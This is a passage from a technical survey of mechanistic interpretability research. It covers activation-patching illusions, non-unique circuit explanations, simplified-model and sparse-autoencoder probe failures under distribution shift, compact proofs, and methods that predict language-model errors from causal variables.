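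The reply's criticism of the factual experiment is more convincing. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only make the model return the other prompt's answer. This criticism does not apply to the indirect object experiment, which tested on new names, places and sentence templates.

Both teams found name order in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70%. The teams still disagree about what to conclude from the MLP direction. The MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out, because there is no agreed definition of the true explanation. They consider it unlikely, because similar pairs would have to exist in nearly every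 MLP layer between two parts that communicate. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries every signal passed on at a position, and checking more than the final effect on the output.

### Attention patterns that do not show the algorithm

Looking at one component without intervening can be misleading too. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]". A programmer would keep track of this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when it is closed. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to work this way, attending to the last unmatched opening bracket.

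Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer does not need such a head. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer records only each bracket's type and its depth, which is the number of brackets still open at that point. Let u be what a bracket adds to the second layer's attention sum, which is its value vector times its attention weight before normalisation. To predict correctly at every length, the network must satisfy a balance condition for each matched pair:

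u(opening bracket) + u(closing bracket) = 0

Inserting n copies of a matched pair of brackets into a string doesn't change the right continuation. If each pair adds some nonzero vector p, the attention sum becomes s + np, where s comes from the rest of the string. The network then rescales this sum to a fixed length. As n grows, the result approaches a vector that depends only on p, so the network loses the information in s about which bracket is still open.

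Many different attention patterns can satisfy the balance condition, including uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight. Suppose the value vector is a for "[" at depth 1, b for "(" at depth 2, and −b for the matching ")". For "[()", uniform attention gives a + b − b = a, up to scale, and the MLP layer can use this to detect that "[" is still open. A start token adds a constant vector so that "[" and "[[" don't have the same average, as they could without it.

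Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate strings of nested brackets of any length. The network tracks the nesting perfectly, but its attention pattern does not show it.

Ordinary training also produces varied attention patterns. The researchers trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings shorter than 28 brackets. Every network predicted the final closing bracket at least 97% of the time on similar strings. To compare two networks, the researchers added up the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. Across 40 random starts, the average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when the first layer recorded only each bracket's type and depth, so a more constrained architecture can make the patterns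 much more consistent.

The balance condition, which involves attention and value vectors together, was more informative about behaviour. Networks that violated it less did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and a training penalty that reduced the violation improved accuracy on those strings.

A second theorem supports a similar conclusion about weight matrices. If a transformer with random weights is large enough and has four times as many layers as a target transformer, then with high probability, setting some of its weights to zero can make it approximate the target. Half of the layers approximate the target's computation, and the other half pass their input on unchanged. The layers that pass their input on can be anywhere, including where a researcher chooses to inspect. Two networks made this way can therefore compute different functions but have identical values in the inspected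 matrix.

The theorem shows only that such networks exist, not that training produces them. Wen and colleagues note that their results do not contradict circuit research, which studies how parts work together.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network responds to interventions as a proposed algorithm would. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory and presents it as a common language for a field that must avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that passing the test can mean very little if researchers place no limits on how they match the algorithm's variables to hidden states.

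DAS rotates the hidden state, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two inputs and rotates back. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function φ in place of the rotation:

h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

They proved that, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ gives a perfect match. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, as strings of text can.
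2. Different inputs never produce the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output can be reached from some hidden state.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

Because every input has its own hidden state, φ can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the hidden state, calculates the value of the algorithm's variable, and stores that value in one coordinate and everything else in the other coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ gives a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so φ is carrying out the algorithm rather than the network.

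The researchers also trained such maps with reversible neural networks for φ. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task, but the maps reached 100% IIA even on untrained models of every size. Untrained models do not meet the fifth assumption.

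Flexible maps can also erase findings about where a network represents a variable. In a task of judging whether two pairs of vectors are either both equal or both unequal, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared.

A perfect map may still be hard to learn, or may fail on new data. For one algorithm in the vector task, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. In the indirect object task, maps trained on one set of names had low IIA on a different set, so the 100% scores came from maps tested on the names they were trained on.

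### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Stricter rules for matching variables can still leave more than one explanation. For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These methods reach the same answer through different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, "a or b" and "both" are true in the first method, while "a without b" and "b without a" are false in the second.

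Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They found every part of the network that computes XOR by itself, then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.
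- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

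Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. More demanding tasks may therefore leave fewer explanations, but Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have only ten neurons in total. The whole network must therefore have either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

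These networks are very small, and a two-input logic gate has only four cases to get right. A language model has to handle far more cases, which could rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### Stricter tests or several explanations

One response is to restrict the maps, and Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear ones when there is good reason to think the features are linear. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose with the model's accuracy during training, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. This seems to favour linear maps, but the researchers could not justify the preference formally, and the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

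Linear maps can also miss features that a network stores nonlinearly. They do not prevent the patching illusion either, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 small was linear. Researchers can usefully check either kind of map by running the same search on an untrained network and testing the map on new names.

Another response is to make the causal test stricter. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit with everything else deleted. Adversarial ablation, as used in parameter decomposition, would instead keep the most damaging combination of the other parts. Some of the 85 XOR circuits might fail this test, but more than one might still pass. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments either.

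Researchers could also accept that several explanations are valid. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network. Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly on this basis, since a high IIA means its directions can be used to control the model's behaviour.

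The two descriptions of XOR predict the same output for every input, but their predictions differ when someone changes an intermediate value. Anyone who wants to edit the network therefore needs to know which description applies. Other explanations agree on familiar inputs but differ on new ones, so testing them on new inputs can show which is wrong.

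## Whether an explanation found on familiar inputs holds on new ones

Many explanations replace part of a network with something simpler, such as a few directions or a small circuit. Researchers usually check that the simpler version matches the original on the kind of input they studied. If the explanation is right, the two should also match on new inputs, including those the network gets wrong.

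### Simplified models that stop matching the original

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on nested brackets. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep, and measured how well the networks predicted closing brackets far from the matching opening brackets. The networks were almost perfect on new strings, even when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had not appeared in training. On strings nested up to 20 deep, their accuracy was about 75%.

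The first attention layer works out how deeply nested each bracket is, and the second uses this depth to find the latest unmatched one. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They used singular value decomposition on 1,000 training strings to find the directions along which the queries and keys varied most, and deleted the rest.
- **Clustering.** They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
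- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

The simplified network, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but it often gave different answers on unfamiliar ones, where the original still did well. Simplifying the network by clustering led to the same problem. A version with eight dimensions failed at some nesting depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

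Suppose a score is a + b, where a ranges from −3 to 3 in the training data and b only from −0.1 to 0.1. Deleting b changes the score by at most 0.1, so the simplification looks accurate. If b reaches 2 on new inputs, the simplified score is off by 2. Friedman and colleagues suggest that something similar happened here. The simplified queries and keys kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, and lost finer differences that the network needed for new strings.

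One-hot attention, which does not depend on training data, matched the original on everything except the deeper strings. It did slightly better than the original on those, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the network's performance.

The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Reducing the number of dimensions in one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The largest gap came from a head that seemed to be an induction head. With 16 dimensions left in this head, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages.

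### The indirect object circuit on altered prompts

The explanation of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is a simple rule: find the name that appears twice and choose the other one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that break this rule. They added "Mary was happy" just before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink, so both names appear twice, leaving the rule no name to choose. A longer version mentions Mary three times, so a rule that rejects the most repeated name would answer "John".

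The table shows the average logit difference in favour of "Mary", the right name.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still gave "Mary" the higher score, though by a smaller margin each time. The output of the circuit alone hardly changed, even on prompts where its supposed rule should fail.

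The circuit's success is an artefact of how researchers isolate it. They mean-ablate all the other paths, so the heads that detect repetition receive prompt-specific information only from the second "John". The circuit therefore rejects "John" whatever else the prompt contains. In the full model, one S-inhibition head split its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attended mainly to "John".

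Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The circuits they found contained every head in the original circuit, with an edge overlap of 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. The new edges carried information from the additional names. The list of heads therefore transferred well, but neither the rule nor the isolated circuit predicted how the model's preference would shrink.

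Even on ordinary prompts, a circuit can have a high average score without explaining the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of 26,000 indirect object prompts on which GPT-2 small made 225 errors. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of those errors.

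They therefore measured agreement separately for right and wrong answers. In their main comparison, the published circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong answers. Circuits from three automated methods matched between 11.4% and 41.7% of the wrong answers, even though the researchers had trained or selected these circuits to match the model's full output probabilities.

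Many of the missing errors came from heads outside the published circuit. Restoring 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on the 26,000 prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding the same number of randomly chosen combinations recovered fewer errors. In one example, the restored heads changed where the name movers attended, and the circuit then gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".

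Some of the gap between right answers and errors on other tasks arises because models tend to choose their wrong answers by narrow margins, so a small disturbance can change them. On difficult science questions, one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors. But when Zhang and colleagues considered only right answers with margins as narrow as those of the errors, the circuit matched just 46.7% of them. For indirect objects, a gap remained after this correction.

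### Circuit stability

If a model uses one general method for a task, the same connections should matter in every version of it. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measurement. For each connection e, Sun calculated

c(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)]

Here L is a measure of performance and E is an average over examples. The formula gives every connection an importance score, instead of sorting connections into a circuit and everything outside it. Sun then ranked the connections for two versions of a task and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

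Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2b, using numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the combinations formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers does not change the sum. The model's accuracy also depended on the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy was much lower for adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one than for adding two six-digit numbers, and these two combinations were also in different groups.

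It is not always better for a model's circuits to stay the same across versions of a task. In logical expressions that contain only "not", extra brackets never change the answer, so a model should treat expressions with and without them alike. Phi-1.5, a small language model, used significantly different circuits for the two, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", brackets could change the order of evaluation, so the circuits should have differed. They did, and accuracy was much more stable. Interpreting the correlation therefore requires knowing which versions of a task should share a method.

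The measurement is also more useful for diagnosis than for forecasting. Calculating the importance scores for seven-digit sums requires examples of such sums, and anyone who has those can test the model on them directly. Sun's results show that circuits and accuracy often change together, but not that one change causes the other.

### Sparse autoencoder probes under shift

Researchers might expect SAE features to transfer well to new inputs. If one latent represents a concept, a probe that uses only that latent can fit fewer accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses the whole hidden state.

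In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Gemma-2-9B with eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples. For example, they changed the language of some prompts and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Probes on sparse autoencoder latents often did worse than ordinary linear probes on the hidden state.

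One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled as tracking mentions of living rooms had an AUC-ROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. The researchers then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active in English and not active at all in French. The label was correct for English text, but a reader could not have predicted from it that the latent would fail in French.

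The researchers also checked whether the probes had relied on irrelevant latents. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks this raised the AUC-ROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had dropped under the shift. The probes seemed to fail mainly because even relevant latents did not transfer.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 with probes for harmful requests. They trained the probes on some datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. A linear probe on the hidden state had an AUC-ROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. Probes on about 20 SAE latents also classified familiar prompts almost perfectly, but did noticeably worse on new ones.

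The SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state left out some useful information. Training a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the hidden state itself lowered performance by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers showed a similar pattern, matching the original models closely on familiar inputs but less closely on new ones.

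The comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. An early version of the dataset had questions only among the harmless requests, and Smith and colleagues noticed this because an SAE latent for question marks separated the two classes so well. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, and removing them helped the linear probe too.

Linear probes do not always transfer well to new kinds of input. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether Gemma 2 had enough information to answer a question. On reading-comprehension questions like those in training, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best single SAE latents about 80%. On other kinds of question, the accuracy of both varied widely. For example, the linear probe did badly when the model had to recognise whether a name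 belonged to a celebrity, while a few SAE latents did considerably better.

The SAE contained latents that worked on the new datasets, but a search on the original data did not always find them. In layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but these had not ranked highest on reading comprehension. Combining several top latents improved accuracy on familiar questions but did no better than the best single latent on new ones. Part of the failure therefore came from how researchers choose latents, rather than from what the SAE had learned.

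### A bracket counter with predictable mistakes

The strongest evidence for an explanation comes when it predicts a specific mistake that researchers then observe. Gao and colleagues did this with one of their weight-sparse transformers. The model had to close a Python list with one bracket if the list was flat and two if it was nested. Its circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a "bracket detector".
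2. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every earlier token, so its output is the average of the detector over the text so far. The model uses this average as its estimate of nesting depth.
3. A second attention head acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

The weakness is in the second step, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. If m of the n tokens are opening brackets, the average is m/n.

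| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full model, not just the circuit. As a nested list grew longer, the depth signal shrank and the model began to close the list with a single bracket. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

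Ordinary dense models of similar ability also did worse on long lists. This suggests that they use a similar average, but the evidence is weaker than for the sparse model because the researchers had not traced the dense models' circuits, and a model could do worse on long lists for other reasons.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Researchers have also predicted errors in a much larger model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to estimate how many characters are on the current line, how long the lines are and whether the next word fits. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the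 model should start a new line.

Character counts lie along a curve in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among the averages. Ten features covered different stretches of the curve. One, for instance, was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. They call such a curve a manifold, a shape that looks like a simple line or surface up close.

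Line widths lie on a similar curve, and attention heads compare the two by rotating one relative to the other. A flat circle illustrates the idea, although the real curves twist through more dimensions. Place a count i at an angle of 2i degrees and a width k at 2k degrees. If a head turns the counts forward by 10 degrees, its score for the pair is

score = cos(2k − 2i − 10°)

The score peaks at 1 when k − i = 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters remain. With a width of 50, the score is 1 at count 45 and 0.64 at count 20. The same head works for a width of 80, where the score is 1 at count 75. If the model stored each number as a length along a single direction, multiplying the count by the width would give larger scores for larger numbers, with no peak near the end of the line.

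A single head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. In the example, three and seven remaining characters give the same score. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines several of these "boundary heads", which respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line.

The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. A classifier using such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC-ROC of 0.91.

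To check that the model uses these curves, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the end of the example with the average for other character counts. Replacing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting those dimensions increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for text that would disrupt the count. The counting heads usually attend from one line break to the previous one. In other kinds of text, some of these heads attended instead to "@@", which marks sections in a standard format for listing code changes. In that format, a line's count may need to start after the symbol. The researchers predicted that "@@" would mislead the heads in ordinary prose.

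The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to it, and the model, which had given a line break a probability of 0.79, no longer predicted one. As a control, they tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that disrupted the prediction most were mainly symbols used in code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to have a larger effect.

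This test supports the mechanism more strongly than a fall in accuracy alone would, because the researchers predicted both the error and the change in attention that accompanied it. But they found "@@" by examining the same heads in a wider range of text, and could not have chosen it from the line-breaking examples alone.

### Proofs that cover every input in a set

Tests like these cover only inputs someone thought to try. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, and an explanation of the network can make the proof much shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method, called compact proofs, which Wu and colleagues used for group multiplication. A program takes the network's parameters and a proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The program must assume the worst case for accuracy wherever the explanation leaves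 something out.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method on a simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 networks, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were correct on 99.92% of inputs on average.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 20, 18, 18, 18, the number 20 therefore gets about 12 times as much attention as each 18, or 80% of the total, and the network outputs 20.

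The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter one separates the part that determines where the network attends from the part that copies, and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proof in the table also relies on how each part works internally.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
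| Separate the parts of the network | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use how each part works | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

Separating the parts reduces the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing, although the networks were just as accurate.

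The guarantees fall because the parameters contain small irregularities that the explanation does not describe. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and 30 unexplained terms could each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If their signs are random, the total change is typically about 0.5, and the answer stays right. If all 30 lower the lead, they reduce it by 3 points, and the answer becomes wrong. A proof that cannot rule this out has to count the input as a possible error. Gross and colleagues call these terms "structureless" errors, and found that their worst-case size can grow quickly from one component to the next.

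Gross and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, studied small networks that had each learned a single task. A large language model has many more layers, so worst-case errors have more chances to build up, and it can't be run on every possible input. The proofs also need an exact definition of the possible inputs and the right answers. Such a definition is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for most of the tasks people give language models.

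## Predicting a language model's errors from its causal variables

Huang and colleagues tried to estimate whether a language model will answer each new input correctly, using variables that earlier causal research had found inside language models. They reasoned that a model must compute certain intermediate values to solve a task reliably, such as which of two names came first, so if it fails to compute them on a new input, its answer is probably wrong.

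### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained their predictors only on in-distribution examples with known right answers, then tested them on new in-distribution prompts and on two altered versions of each task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Give the name that appears only once | Chinese names; reworded prompt |
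| Price range | Say whether a price lies between two limits | Different currency symbol; typos |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | Prompt in another language; different worked examples |
| Multiple choice | Pick the right option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a fifth option claiming that the answer is A |
| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books | Longer passages; reworded prompt |

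None of these changes affects how the task should be solved, and the researchers chose changes that made the model less accurate. The drop ranged from 1 percentage point for longer Harry Potter passages to 27 points for reworded indirect object prompts.

Each predictor's score is its AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

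### Four ways to predict an error

The simplest predictor is the model's own confidence. If c_t is the probability that the model gave to token t of its output, the score is

confidence = (1/n) Σ_t log c_t

The researchers averaged over either the first n tokens or only the tokens that state the answer. They also tried two settings of temperature, which controls how even the probabilities are.

The second predictor is a correctness probe, a linear probe that estimates the probability that the model's answer is right. The standard version takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input.

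The two new methods start from a short program that describes how the model solves the task. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds where the model stores the program's variables, using only ID prompts that the model answered correctly. Counterfactual simulation then copies a variable's part of the hidden state from the test prompt into k of these verified prompts and checks the answers:

score = (1/k) Σ_i 1[answer to verified prompt i after the swap = expected answer]

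The verified prompts differ in many ways that should not matter, so a high score means that the copied variable controls the answer whatever else the hidden state contains. A second version of the method uses the probabilities of the first few expected tokens, which removes the need to extract an answer from the text.

Value probing avoids these extra runs of the model. A trained linear classifier predicts the variable's value from the hidden state, and the score is the highest probability it assigns to any value, max_i p_i(x). A hidden state that lies between two values gets a low score.

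### A price-range example

The program for the price task has two variables. P is true if the item costs more than the lower limit, and Q is true if it costs less than the upper limit. The answer is yes only if both are true. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers found P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the item's price.

Suppose the test prompt asks whether an item that costs £12.50 is between £5 and £10. Then P should be true and Q false. The table shows one swap for each variable.

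| Verified prompt | Its own P and Q | Original answer | Copied from the test prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 to $8, item $6 | True, true | Yes | Q (false) | No |
| $3 to $8, item $1 | False, true | No | P (true) | Yes |

If the model compared £12.50 with £10 correctly, copying Q should change the first answer to no. If the unfamiliar currency symbol disrupted the comparison, the answer may stay yes, which counts as a failure. With eight verified prompts for each variable, 15 expected answers out of 16 would give a score of 0.94, and 9 out of 16 would give 0.56. The lower score suggests the model's answer to the test prompt is wrong.

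In this task, anyone who can work out P and Q from the prompt already knows the right answer and could compare it with the model's. The method may be more useful for a task such as naming a city's country, where no formula gives the answer. For such a task, the expected answer can be the model's own answer to the test prompt, and the score then measures whether the variable alone is enough to reproduce that answer in other prompts.

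### Results on familiar and altered prompts

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten out-of-distribution settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier baselines. The table shows five of the settings, with the best of the four confidence scores in each.

| Change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
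| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Cities, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| Multiple choice, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

The gains are large in the first two rows, where researchers know the whole program. In the other three rows, the lead over confidence is 0.04 or less, and for the reworded Harry Potter prompts it is smaller than the variation between repeats of the experiment. Counterfactual simulation also depended on extracting the answer from the output. The version that uses the first few tokens scored 0.624 with the different currency and 0.655 on the reworded Harry Potter prompts.

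On familiar prompts, simpler methods often predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did, or better. Confidence scored higher on multiple choice (0.810 against 0.785), and the correctness probe scored higher on price ranges (0.955 against 0.907). The probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

In an additional experiment on cities, the gap between confidence scores and counterfactual simulation grew with the size of the shift. The prompt included two worked examples, both from one country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931.

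Value probing was much less reliable, scoring only 0.603 even on familiar city prompts. One likely reason is that it measures how clearly the hidden state encodes some value, whether or not that value is right. It can therefore give a prompt a high score when the hidden state clearly encodes the wrong country for a city.

Some of the benefit comes from knowing which location to probe. With Chinese names, a correctness probe scored 0.806 at the location of the causal variable and 0.607 at the last token. But on reworded indirect object prompts, a probe on parts of the hidden state with no known causal role scored higher than the probe on the causal variable (0.749 against 0.665).

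### Applying the method to computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) adapted both causal methods to programming. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged, with a single yes or no, whether each was correct. Averaged over correct and incorrect programs, these verdicts were right only 57% to 74% of the time, so it would help to know which verdicts to trust.

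The researchers used DAS to find six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict. They trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the other two. The table shows the average AUC-ROC for predicting whether a verdict is right.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
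|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods transferred better than the ordinary probe. On average, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead.

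The predictors did worse when the kind of programming task changed. When trained on competition problems and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The causal methods also had no advantage at predicting whether the program itself, rather than the verdict on it, was correct.

To a large extent, the predictors detected how difficult the problem was. Among programs that Qwen3-Coder had written for the same problem, the trained methods picked out the right verdicts in a new language with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.62. In another test, a probe that read the model's hidden state before it wrote any code predicted whether the program would be correct as well as a probe that read the model's later judgement of the finished program (0.891 against 0.886 in the same language).

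Value probing worked as well as counterfactual simulation for Qwen3-Coder, unlike in Huang and colleagues' results. The benefit therefore came from the directions DAS had learned, and the swaps at prediction time added nothing. In new languages, six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned ones.

### Why a variable with a high IIA can predict poorly

Across different locations and numbers of dimensions, Huang and colleagues found that a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that have the expected effect, usually went with a higher AUC-ROC for predicting whether the model's output is correct on familiar prompts. The relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1, and some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly on altered prompts. Their poster makes the stronger claim that IIA "reliably predicts"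 whether the output is correct.

The likely reason is that the model computes these early variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Suppose swaps of one variable succeed for 99% of the prompts the model answers correctly and 98% of those it gets wrong. A single swap then predicts correctness with an AUC-ROC of (1 + 0.99 − 0.98)/2 = 0.505, barely better than guessing. If swaps of another variable succeed for 95% of the correctly answered prompts and 55% of the others, its IIA on correctly answered prompts is lower, but its AUC-ROC is 0.70. A variable helps predict errors only if its swaps fail more often on prompts the model gets wrong, and an IIA calculated from correctly answered prompts doesn't measure that difference.

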